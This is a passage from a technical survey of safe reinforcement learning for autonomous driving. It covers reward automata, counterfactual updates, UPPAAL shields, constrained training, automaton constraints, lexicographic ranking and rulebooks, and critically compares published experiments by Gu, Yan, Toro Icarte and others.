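The product state makes learning slower, because the agent must learn about the same road once for every machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues reduce this slowdown with counterfactual updates. The program has the machine's rules, so after each real step it can calculate the reward and next state the machine would have produced from each of its other states. The agent then learns from all of these outcomes.

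Suppose the car drives into a junction without stopping. The stop-line machine gives two experiences for the price of one:

| Version | Machine state before | Reward | Machine state after |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | u₀, has not stopped | −10 | u₀ |
| The same move after a stop | u₁, has stopped | +1 | u₀ |

The agent learns that entering after a stop is worth +1, even if it has never yet stopped at a line.

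This works because the machine does not affect the road, so the car would have moved the same way from either machine state. The learning algorithm must also be "off-policy", meaning it can learn from actions that its current policy would not have chosen. Q-learning can do this, but PPO, the algorithm in the key-and-door experiment, is not designed for it. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that tabular Q-learning with counterfactual updates still converges to an optimal policy, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every product state.

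Counterfactual updates can greatly improve learning. In one test, a simulated running robot with six joints had to run back and forth between two points, with a reward of 1,000 per lap and a small penalty for using force. With counterfactual updates, the agents averaged nine laps per 1,000-step episode by the end of training. Without them, the same algorithm was still no better than random after 30 million steps, which took more than three days. The updates helped because a robot that reaches point A by chance while the automaton's next target is point B still learns how to reach A.

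Counterfactual updates helped only a little, and unreliably, in a second task, where the robot had to run in one direction past a series of markers and only the last one carried a reward. Changing the machine state in imagination doesn't bring the robot any closer to that marker. Learning a separate policy for each transition of the machine worked best here, but each policy is trained to finish its own stage as fast as possible, whatever comes next. In the lap task, a robot using this method reached the turning points at full speed and overshot them, and it completed only about six laps. A car trained this way might reach a junction too fast to turn.

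Counterfactual updates also take more computation per step, since the program makes one update for each machine state. The 31-state stop rule would need 31 updates per step, although a graphics processor can do many of these at once.

Generating a version of each experience for every automaton state would do almost nothing for Gu's automaton. Its next state depends only on the current conditions, so if the reward depends on the state the car enters, all four versions of an experience have the same reward and outcome. The agent would learn only that the automaton state u makes no difference. The same is true of the highway machine of Yan and colleagues. The technique helps when the automaton's next state also depends on its current state.

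### Removing unsafe actions with a shield

A reward can discourage a dangerous action, but an agent in training has to try the action before the reward has any effect. A shield prevents this by removing the action from the agent's choices. UPPAAL builds one in three steps, which *SOS* (2019) sets out:

1. It turns the model into a game between the car and everything else, ignoring probabilities. Other vehicles may now do anything the model allows, however unlikely.
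2. It searches for a safe strategy, which gives the set of safe actions for each state.
3. It restores the probabilities and runs reinforcement learning, with the agent choosing only from these sets.

David, Jensen and colleagues explain in *Uppaal Stratego* that the learned strategy keeps the safe strategy's guarantee because learning only narrows the choices. They recommend starting from the most permissive strategy, which leaves the agent as many safe actions as possible.

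The search for a shield in step 2 is more demanding than the earlier check for a safe path. The check succeeds if the car has at least one safe drive when the other vehicles cooperate, whereas a shield exists only if the car can stay safe whatever they do. If the check succeeds but the search fails, Gu concludes that other vehicles can force the car off its safe path, and he suggests changing the car's behaviour or letting it decide more often.

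A permissive shield still allows some very poor driving. Gu and colleagues point out that at a left turn it may let the car wait until the time limit is nearly up, or go straight on and come back. The reward automaton guides the choice among the safe options. It also covers near misses, because Gu's shield forbids only collisions and leaving the road, while the automaton enters its unsafe state, S4, at three times the collision distance.

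Computing a shield requires an exhaustive search of the model, which can be slow. For the ten traffic scenarios mentioned earlier, with drives of ten time units, the search took between 54 milliseconds and 29 seconds. Search time grows faster than linearly with the length of the drive, while the time for learning under the finished shield grows only linearly. Another option is to train without a shield, verify the learned strategy, and train again with more episodes if it fails. Gu and colleagues found that repeating this process could take longer in total than the exhaustive search, but it remains possible when the model is too large to search.

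The shield also has to stay in place after training, because the agent has never tried the actions it blocked and its value estimates for them are meaningless.

### Gu's left turn

Gu tested his automaton on a single scenario, the left turn mentioned earlier. He trained it with UPPAAL's Q-learning on a laptop, using either the automaton or the hand-weighted reward from earlier, with and without a shield:

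| Reward | Shield | Episodes | Learning time | Time per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton | No | 20 | 15.1 s | 0.76 s |
| Hand-weighted | No | 500 | 310.8 s | 0.62 s |
| Automaton | Yes | 20 | 15.1 s | 0.76 s |
| Hand-weighted | Yes | 20 | 16.0 s | 0.80 s |

Computing the shield took another 34.8 seconds. Without the shield, the automaton cut the learning time by a factor of 20 compared with the hand-weighted reward, entirely because it needed fewer episodes. The two rewards had practically equal learning times when the shield was used. Gu attributes the difference to the hand-weighted reward guiding exploration less efficiently, which matters when no shield narrows the search.

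The shield may also have removed most of the automaton's advantage. In Gu's 100 simulations with a shield and this experiment's settings, the car never came closer than the safe distance. If the same held during learning, the automaton never entered S4, and both rewards gave the car a constant amount for safety. In that case, the shielded comparison tested only progress and comfort. It also couldn't reveal a small difference between the rewards, since 20 episodes were enough for both.

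Gu doesn't explain how he chose 20 and 500 episodes. In the earlier experiments, Gu and colleagues raised the number of episodes until the learned strategy passed verification, and timed only the final round. If he did the same here, the reported times depend on which episode counts he tried and leave out the failed attempts. He reports only one timing for each combination, so readers can't tell how much the times vary between runs.

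The hand-weighted reward probably benefited from weights Gu chose with the automaton's help, but another set of weights might have needed far fewer than 500 episodes.

### What UPPAAL was asked to maximize

A more serious doubt is whether UPPAAL maximized comparable quantities with the two rewards. With the automaton, Gu had it maximize the sum of the three running totals, but with the hand-weighted reward, he gave it the formula for the reward at a single moment. The comparison is fair only if UPPAAL adds up that formula's values over the drive, as an ordinary learning library would.

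UPPAAL's documentation says that the query optimizes an expression within a time limit or when a goal condition becomes true, but it does not specify whether the tool uses the expression's final value or its sum over the run. The example of David and colleagues suggests the final value. In it, several people share a newspaper, and the query minimizes one person's waiting time, measured by a stopwatch that runs only while that person waits. The stopwatch's last reading is already the total wait, so adding up its readings would count early waiting repeatedly. Gu, however, writes that scores accumulate during exploration, which suggests a sum.

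The difference matters a great deal. Here are three drives of ten time units, with one reading per unit. The car in the first two is moving towards the goal throughout but hasn't arrived:

| Drive | Weighted reward, final value | Weighted reward, summed | Automaton's totals at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too close for nine units, then normal | 16 | 70 | −6 |
| Normal for nine units, then uncomfortable | 15 | 159 | 28 |
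| Arrives on the sixth unit, then parks at the goal | 11 | 240 | 22 |

If UPPAAL uses the final value of the hand-weighted reward rather than its sum, the ranking of the three drives reverses. The reckless drive then ranks first, and the only drive that reaches the goal ranks last.

The shielded and unshielded runs also ended differently. With the shield, Gu's query stopped a run as soon as the car reached the goal. The car had just made progress into the goal area, so even the final value of the weighted reward was 115 or 116 for a safe arrival. Without the shield, the run continued to the time limit, and a car that had arrived early and parked would get 11. This difference could explain why the same reward needed 20 episodes in one case and 500 in the other, even if the automaton has no special merit.

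If UPPAAL adds up the expression instead, the hand-weighted reward works as intended, but the automaton's totals give early steps more weight than late ones, as described earlier. The two rewards therefore still differ in more than their structure. Gu could remove the doubt by accumulating the hand-weighted reward in its own clock, with the formula as the clock's rate, and repeating the experiment with the same stopping rule throughout.

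### A safe distance that depends on speed

Yan and colleagues provide a larger driving experiment, with more traffic and more comparisons. Their safety condition asks whether the car could still avoid a collision if the vehicle in front braked as hard as possible. In the simplest case, the gap has to exceed

v·t + v² / 2b − w² / 2b′

where v is the car's speed, w is the speed of the vehicle in front, b and b′ are their strongest braking rates, and t is the reaction time. The first two terms are the distance the car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the other vehicle covers while stopping. A separate formula handles cases where the two vehicles would come closest while both are still moving.

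If the car and the vehicle ahead can both brake at 6 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 10 metres per second with a reaction time of 0.125 seconds needs a gap of 7.5 metres behind a vehicle travelling at 5. If both are travelling at 10, it needs only 1.25 metres. The paper uses the same symbol for the reaction time and the simulator's time step of 0.125 seconds, so the agents probably trained with gaps this small. With a reaction time of one second, which is closer to a human driver's, the gap at equal speeds would be 10 metres.

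The reward machine applies the rule only to the vehicle in front when the car keeps its lane, and to all four surrounding vehicles when it changes lane. These checks determine which of its four states the machine is in. Only the two safe states give a reward, which is the ratio of actual to desired speed. The reward has no comfort term, so the agent loses no reward by braking hard or weaving between lanes as long as it keeps its speed up.

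The desired speed is normally the speed limit. It drops to the speed of the vehicle in front when that vehicle is near and any of the four gaps is too small, so that a car stuck behind slower traffic can still earn a full reward. But unless the program caps the ratio of actual to desired speed, the agent earns extra for quickly approaching a slow vehicle when another is alongside. For example, a car doing 10 metres per second behind one doing 5 normally earns 1 per step while the gap in front is safe. If a vehicle in the next lane is too close, the desired speed falls to 5 and the reward doubles to 2.

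A collision sensor adds a penalty, which is 320 in the merging and exiting tasks. With the paper's discount of 0.99, a perfect episode of 320 steps has a discounted return of at most about 96. The penalty can't be the main source of safety, because driving can have a higher expected return than standing still even if nearly one attempt in four ends in an immediate crash.

### Eleven networks and a table of safe actions

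It comes from a filter that works much like a shield. Yan and colleagues first merge the two lane changes into one action, leaving Faster, Idle, Slower and LaneChange. A table then lists the allowed actions for all 16 combinations of the four safety checks. These are some of its rows:

| Vehicles that are too close | Allowed actions |
|---|---|
| None | All four |
| Only the one in front | Slower, LaneChange |
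| Only the one behind | Faster, Idle, LaneChange |
| Those in front and behind, in the same lane | LaneChange |
| All four | Idle |

Eleven neural networks learn to choose actions. One chooses among all four actions, four each choose among three, and six each choose between two. If the first network picks a forbidden action, the program switches to a network without that action, and repeats this until it finds an allowed one. Each network has 37 inputs, which matches the 29 measurements plus the four safety checks and the four machine states, so the agent apparently observes the machine's state.

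Unlike a UPPAAL shield, this table has no safety proof. It is based only on the current gaps, so an allowed action may lead to a situation where no action is safe. When vehicles are too close on all sides, "idle" is only the least bad option.

The system was trained and tested in the CARLA simulator, in episodes of up to 40 seconds. The car's top speed is 10 metres per second (36 km/h), which is slow for a highway. The program reads the exact positions of all vehicles from the simulator, so the automaton never receives the wrong labels that a real sensor would produce.

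### How much the machine added

In the hardest two-lane test, vehicles in the next lane sometimes force their way in front of the car. The chance is one in nine for an aggressive driver and one in 27 for a cautious one, at most once per vehicle in each episode. Yan and colleagues removed one part of their system at a time:

| System | Training episodes without a collision | Test episodes without a collision | Average test reward |
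|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 92.9% | 155 |
| Without the reward machine | 98.3% | 87.1% | 70 |
| Without the filter | 74.3% | 38.8% | 26 |
| Without the mapping functions | 0% | 37.7% | −83 |

The mapping functions reduce the set of actions and adapt the two-lane rules to other roads. They also treat a vehicle near the lane boundary as being in both lanes, which helps when another car cuts in.

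With the other parts in place, removing the reward machine raised the collision rate by 5.8 percentage points, from 7.1% to 12.9%, and removing the filter raised it by 54.1 points, to 61.2%. These effects can't be added up as shares of the total because the parts depend on each other. The three drops in score add up to 115 percentage points, more than the complete system's score.

Results from the other methods in the study support the same conclusion. One method combines safe-action checking with the mapping functions but has no reward machine, and it avoided collisions in 87.5% of the same tests. In ordinary two-lane traffic, that method and the complete system both avoided collisions in every test episode, with average rewards of 214 and 218 respectively. A standard agent with a weighted reward and no filter avoided collisions only 8.6% of the time, but it also lacked the mapping functions,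 so its poor result can't be attributed to the weights alone.

The automaton may have improved the quality of driving more than its safety. Without it, the average test reward fell by 85. The extra collisions can account for at most about 37 of that, even if each one ruined an otherwise perfect episode and lowered its reward by 320. The rest must come from slower driving or smaller gaps. However, the test reward for expressway driving is made up of relative speed and safe-distance checks, which favours an agent whose training reward used the same quantities.

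The paper doesn't specify what reward replaced the machine's, and a badly chosen substitute would make the machine look better than it is. It also doesn't report how much the results varied between training runs, so some of the 5.8 points could be luck. Finally, it doesn't explain how the complete system could train without a collision and then collide in 7.1% of its tests.

### What each comparison isolates

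| Comparison | What changed | Result | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toro Icarte and colleagues, lap task | Counterfactual updates; same machine and reward | Nine laps against no better than random | The benefit of letting the learner use the machine's rules |
| Gu, no shield | Structure, numbers and possibly what UPPAAL adds up | 20 episodes against 500 | No single cause |
| Gu, with shield | The same, with collisions ruled out | 20 episodes each | Mostly progress and comfort |
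| Yan and colleagues, machine removed | The machine's reward, for an unspecified substitute | 92.9% against 87.1% without a collision | The machine's contribution on top of a filter |
| Yan and colleagues, filter removed | The choice of allowed actions | 92.9% against 38.8% | The filter's contribution on top of a machine |
| MoVEMo racing car | Automata and goals together | Faster training, less so in traffic | No single cause |
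| Cart-pole with a "stuck" formula | One extra machine that ends episodes | All ten agents crossed the track | The extra machine, but not why it worked |

The HPRS experiments don't help here, because that reward has no automaton.

For driving, the best available estimate of the automaton's contribution is the 5.8 points in the highway study, but this depends on what replaced the automaton, which is unknown. It also reflects the reward's content rather than the use of an automaton. As explained earlier, a plain if-then rule could give the same rewards as either driving automaton, apart from Gu's collision rule, and an agent with the same inputs should learn equally well from it. In the lap task, by contrast, the right direction depends on which point the robot visited last, so the agent needs the machine's memory, and the counterfactual updates need its rules. No driving experiment described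 here has used such a task to compare an automaton with a well-tuned weighted reward that has the same memory.

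## Other ways to put safety first

A reward automaton gives each situation its own reward, but the agent still maximizes a single number, so enough progress can outweigh a small risk of a crash. Several other methods handle safety separately from that number. Each limits this trade-off in a different way, but none removes it completely.

### A cap on expected violations

Constrained training gives the agent two signals, a reward and a cost, and seeks the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost stays within a budget d. Berducci and Grosu set the cost to 1 when the agent violates a safety requirement, which also ends the episode, and 0 otherwise. The expected cost is then the probability of failure, discounted by how late the failure comes. The designer can therefore state an acceptable risk directly instead of working out which penalty would produce it.

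The usual algorithm maximizes the return minus λ times the cost. The multiplier λ acts like a penalty, but the program adjusts it during training with a step size ν:

λ ← max(0, λ + ν(measured cost − d))

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty weight on violations, which rises when the policy exceeds the violation limit and falls when the policy is safely below it.

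The crash penalty λ may never settle. Suppose each drive offers one chance to overtake, which gains 20 in reward and adds a crash risk of one in 500, and the safety limit allows one crash in 1,000 drives. The best policy overtakes half the time. But the agent always overtakes when λ is below 10,000, which makes λ rise, and never overtakes when λ is above 10,000, which makes λ fall. The policy therefore keeps switching between too risky and too cautious.

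Several methods try to damp these swings. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses an engineering controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, change the formula so that the best multiplier for the current policy no longer jumps between its extremes. Their agents met the average cost budget in all six reported settings.

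Collisions within the budget carry no penalty, so an agent that can make more progress by taking risks will use the whole allowance, but no amount of progress justifies exceeding it. Because the budget is an average, a car could use its entire allowance at one junction and drive carefully everywhere else. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this with a network that learns a separate multiplier for each state, but warns that such a network can penalize safe places near a hazard too heavily.

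Discounting weakens the cap further. With a discount of 0.99, a failure at step 459 has a discounted cost of 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or just under 0.01. At ten steps per second, a car that is certain to crash after 46 seconds therefore meets a budget of 1%. A designer who wants the budget to limit the probability of failure per drive should leave the cost undiscounted.

The cap applies to the finished policy, and the agent may exceed it during training. Berducci and Grosu therefore test each new policy before using it. They estimate the new policy's cost from drives recorded with the old one, giving more weight to drives whose actions the new policy is more likely to take. They adopt the new policy only if a statistical upper bound on that cost, set at 95% confidence in their experiment, is low enough. On a cart-pole task with a well-chosen learning rate, the test slowed training. With a rate ten times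 higher, it prevented the large swings in cost that occurred in ordinary training.

However, the 95% applies to each update separately. If 20 updates each had an independent 5% chance of making safety worse, the chance that at least one did would be 64%. The test is also weak for rare crashes. If none of the recorded drives contains a crash, every estimate and the upper bound are zero, whatever the true risk.

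### Reading the constraint from an automaton

A designer can also use an automaton to define the constraint. Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, start with an STL formula and translate it into an automaton. Their program then separates what the agent must avoid from what it must achieve:

1. It finds the dead ends, the states from which the agent can no longer complete the task.
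2. For each other state, it collects the conditions that lead into a dead end. Their negation is the safety constraint in that state.
3. The remaining transitions give the agent its next subgoals.

The constraint can therefore change during the task. If the task is "avoid the area until you reach the first goal, then go to the second", the constraint no longer applies once the agent reaches the first goal.

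The agent learns to predict the smallest safety margin it will have from now on, rather than the sum of its costs. It chooses the action with the highest expected reward among those whose predicted margin is above zero. It also learns from some failed attempts by treating them as successful attempts to reach wherever it ended up.

Manganaris and colleagues tested this on a simulated point, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot. They compared it with a reward machine that used counterfactual updates and shaping, and ended the episode at a violation. These are the ranges of success rates across the three robots:

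| Task | Automaton constraint | Reward machine |
|---|---|---|
| Two goals in order | 84–100% | 0–1% |
| Two goals in any order | 93–99% | 0–61% |
| One goal, avoiding an area | 85–100% | 3–4% |
| Two goals, avoiding an area until the first | 60–98% | 0–3% |
| Endless circuit, avoiding an area | 63–83% | 0% |

The reward machine also did badly on the first two tasks, which have nothing to avoid, so the constraint can't explain the whole difference. Without the relabelled attempts, the new method's average success fell from 92% to 13%. The constraint mattered too. When the researchers replaced the smallest margin with a conventional sum of costs, success on the tasks with something to avoid fell from 75% to 5%.

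The method provably converges to an optimal policy when there are finitely many states and actions, which was not the case for these robots. The limit also applies to the *expected* smallest margin. If a manoeuvre has a 90% chance of a margin of 0.5 and a 10% chance of a violation scored as −1, the expected margin is 0.35, and the agent may choose the manoeuvre. When outcomes are random, the agent may still accept a considerable risk of collision to make progress, unless the designer raises the limit.

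The method would find no safety constraint in Gu's automaton, because the car can leave each of the four states. The designer would first have to add a collision state with no exit.

### Comparing actions one goal at a time

Caps have no order of priority. *LPPG-RL* (2025) points out that when constraints conflict, there may be no policy that satisfies them all, and an unranked set doesn't show which to break. A lexicographic order shows this because a lower goal is used only to choose between options that tie on every higher one.

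In practice, researchers often let reward decide between policies that are not equally safe. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy on recorded data, alternating between updates that lower its cost and updates that raise its reward. The reward updates accept any policy within a cost budget, not only the safest ones, so they can trade safety for reward within that budget, as constrained training does.

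A strict order has the opposite problem, because two learned estimates are almost never exactly equal. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) warn that an agent may then stay parked, giving up a lot of progress for a negligible gain in clearance. Their paper has the same main title, *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, as the paper on "Safety First" preferences discussed earlier. It ranks five goals: safety (avoiding collisions and staying on the road), risk (keeping clear of other vehicles), lane keeping, progress and comfort.

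For each goal, a neural network predicts the whole distribution of returns from each action, from the worst cases to the best. The program then compares the actions in four steps:

1. It rescales the predictions for the goal to a common spread.
2. It builds an ideal distribution from the best value that any action offers at each point, from worst case to best case.
3. It scores each action by its average distance from this ideal.
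4. It treats two actions as tied if their scores differ by no more than a tolerance ε, and otherwise eliminates the worse one.

The program starts with safety and passes only tied pairs down to the next goal. It then picks at random among the actions that remain after the last goal. A lower goal cannot reverse a comparison that a higher one has settled, and at least one action always remains.

The tolerance ε determines how much crash risk the car can accept for the sake of progress. If one action has no risk of a crash, another has a crash probability of p, and the program rescales their predictions together, their scores differ by roughly √(2p). With ε = 0.2, the two actions tie on safety whenever p is below about 2%, and with ε = 0.4, whenever it is below about 8%. The ranking for risk may still separate them, but if it doesn't, the car can take the dangerous action to make more progress.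 Raising the collision penalty has no effect because the rescaling cancels the increase. The tolerance also applies again at every decision, so the car can take such risks repeatedly.

Abouelazm and colleagues tested the method in CARLA at three unfamiliar intersections without traffic lights. Some comparison agents used a weighted sum with weights derived from ranked levels, and others averaged the predictions for the five goals. Each cell gives the percentage of drives that ended in a collision, then the percentage that reached the goal. The ranked agents used ε = 0.2.

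| Traffic density | Weighted sum | Averaged goals | Ranked when driving only | Ranked in training too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 / 74 | 40 / 59 | 14 / 82 | 18 / 82 |
| 0.75 | 47 / 51 | 62 / 37 | 28 / 65 | 31 / 68 |
| 1.0 | 54 / 43 | 60 / 39 | 34 / 61 | 35 / 64 |

The ranking clearly helped, although even the ranked agents crashed in about a third of drives in the densest traffic. The researchers prefer the last version, which reached the goal at least as often at every density. But it had more collisions than the version ranked only when driving, and more safety failures in total when cars that left the road are included. It gained arrivals mainly because fewer drives ended with neither an arrival nor a failure. By the paper's own order of priority, the version ranked only when driving should be preferred. The gaps in total safety failures are only one to three percentage points,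 with three training runs per version, so they may be due to chance.

### Choosing between them

| Method | What it guarantees | Main cost | Can progress buy collision risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward automaton with a finite penalty | Safe optimal policies, if outcomes are certain and the penalty is large enough | Calculating the penalty | Yes, at the price the penalty sets |
| Constrained training | Expected cost within the budget at the optimum | Unstable training | Yes, up to the budget |
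| Automaton constraint | A positive expected smallest margin, for finite problems | Graded conditions and a clear dead end | Yes, if outcomes are random |
| Ranked comparison | Lower goals never reverse a settled comparison | A set of predictions and a tolerance for each goal | Yes, within the tolerance |

A designer who has to meet a specific risk figure should start with a cap, because it is the only one of these methods that takes such a figure as input. A reward automaton is more useful when the right reward depends on what happened earlier, or when engineers need to inspect and verify the reward before training. A designer can also combine the two by having the automaton output a cost of 1 for each step in its unsafe state, S4, and rewards in its other states, then using constrained training to cap the expected number of unsafe steps.

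### When the order depends on the situation

All these methods fix the order of priority in advance, but drivers change it. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) describes a Waymo car that swerved out of its lane to avoid a fallen scooter rider, and a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. Most people would approve of the first and worry about the second, although both cars put another goal above lane keeping.

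*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes rulebooks, which were developed for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Rulebooks can handle many such cases without listing exceptions. Each rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates it. For a speed limit, this could be the time spent above the limit multiplied by the largest excess. The designer ranks the rules but may leave some pairs unranked. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule.

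Their example is a car behind an obstacle, with four possible paths:

| Path | Blocked | Leaves the lane | Too close to the obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: stay behind | yes | no | yes | shortest |
| b: squeeze past within the lane | no | no | yes | second |
| c: cross the line | no | yes | no | third |
| d: cross the line by more | no | yes | no | longest |

The rule against being blocked ranks highest and path length lowest. The car takes path b if lane keeping ranks above clearance, and path c if clearance ranks higher. If the designer leaves these two rules unranked, either path is acceptable. Censi and colleagues confirmed with their planner that swapping the two rules changes the path in this way.

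Splitting progress into two rules is the useful step here. The rule for getting past a blockage outranks lane keeping, but the rule for saving distance does not. A car can therefore cross a solid line to pass a parked lorry without also learning to cut corners.

A ranking can also lead to a faster collision. In another planning test, a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second could not avoid hitting one of two approaching vehicles. When all collisions were ranked equally, it swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down. When avoiding collisions that would be its own fault took priority over avoiding others, it stayed in its lane and collided at a higher speed. Censi and colleagues argue that regulators should set such priorities after public debate. Their production rulebook had about 15 rules, and they estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or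 Singapore would take about 200.

*Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions* (Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues, 2024) brings the idea into a learned reward. German law generally forbids crossing a solid line but allows it in some cases when the lane is blocked. In the paper, the rules for avoiding collisions, staying in lane and staying on the road normally all have a coefficient of 1, but the coefficients of the last two fall to 0.1 when the car approaches an obstacle. This is in effect a reward automaton with a normal state and an exception state. The system detects obstacles from the simulator's exact data, so the experiments don't show what happens when the car wrongly detects a blocked lane.

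### Fitting the order to human judgement

*ScenicRules* is a benchmark for testing driving systems against ranked rules. It sorts 19 rules into seven groups so that a designer can reorder whole groups to suit the context. The designer may rank progress above keeping to the correct side of the road for an ambulance on duty, or rank extra distance higher than usual for a car with weak brakes.

Chang and colleagues compared their ranking with human choices between pairs of trajectories in 92 scenarios. One fixed order agreed with the majority choice 81% of the time. A random forest, a standard machine-learning method trained on such choices, reached 82% but is much harder to inspect. Individual people typically agree with the majority about 84% of the time, so there was little room for improvement.

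The researchers then adjusted the order for each scenario, swapping groups whenever this improved agreement but always keeping the most critical safety rules on top. Agreement rose to 86%, which matched the result of trying every possible order. They appear to have measured this agreement on the same judgements they used to choose the orders, rather than on new ones.

One adjustment concerned several pedestrians walking close to the car. The fixed order favoured swerving to keep more distance, but most people preferred the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. The data could not be used to test progress or comfort, so the study doesn't show when people would cross a line to pass a parked lorry.

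### Adding an exception to a reward automaton

Gu leaves rule-breaking of this kind to future work. One possibility is to add states for crossing a line with and without a good reason. These rewards extend the sums in his automaton:

| State | When the automaton is in it | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| S1, S2, S3 | As before, while the car is in its lane | 3, 1, 1 |
| Passing | Over the line, after starting from a blocked lane | 1 |
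| Rule-breaking | Over the line without such a start | 0 |
| S4 | Too close to something | −1 |

Passing the lorry earns the same reward as waiting behind it in S3, so the car loses nothing by passing and earns more once it is driving normally again. Passing earns less than normal driving, which also gives the car an incentive to return to its lane promptly.

Unlike Gu's original design, this automaton needs memory, because once the car is beside the lorry, the lane ahead may be clear, and current measurements no longer show whether the manoeuvre was necessary. S4 needs two versions for the same reason, which brings the total to seven states. With a single S4, a car that crossed the line illegally and then came too close to something could return from S4 to the passing state as if the crossing had been allowed.

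The new rewards still let an agent trade rule-breaking for less waiting. Ten steps of rule-breaking earn 10 less reward than ten steps of waiting, but the agent gains overall if they replace more than five later steps of waiting with normal driving. A designer who wants a firm ban on unjustified crossings would have to cap the time in that state or remove the actions that lead to it.

Before training, the designer should check at least four things:

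- The automaton enters the passing state only if the lane was blocked when the car began to cross.
- Every pass ends within a time limit, with the car back in its lane.
- The model can reach the passing state, so that the first two checks don't hold vacuously.
- The car cannot make the "blocked" condition true by its own behaviour.

The last check matters most if "blocked" means the car has been stationary behind another vehicle for five seconds. A car waiting in a queue at a red light meets that condition, and the automaton would then permit it to overtake the whole queue on the wrong side of the road.
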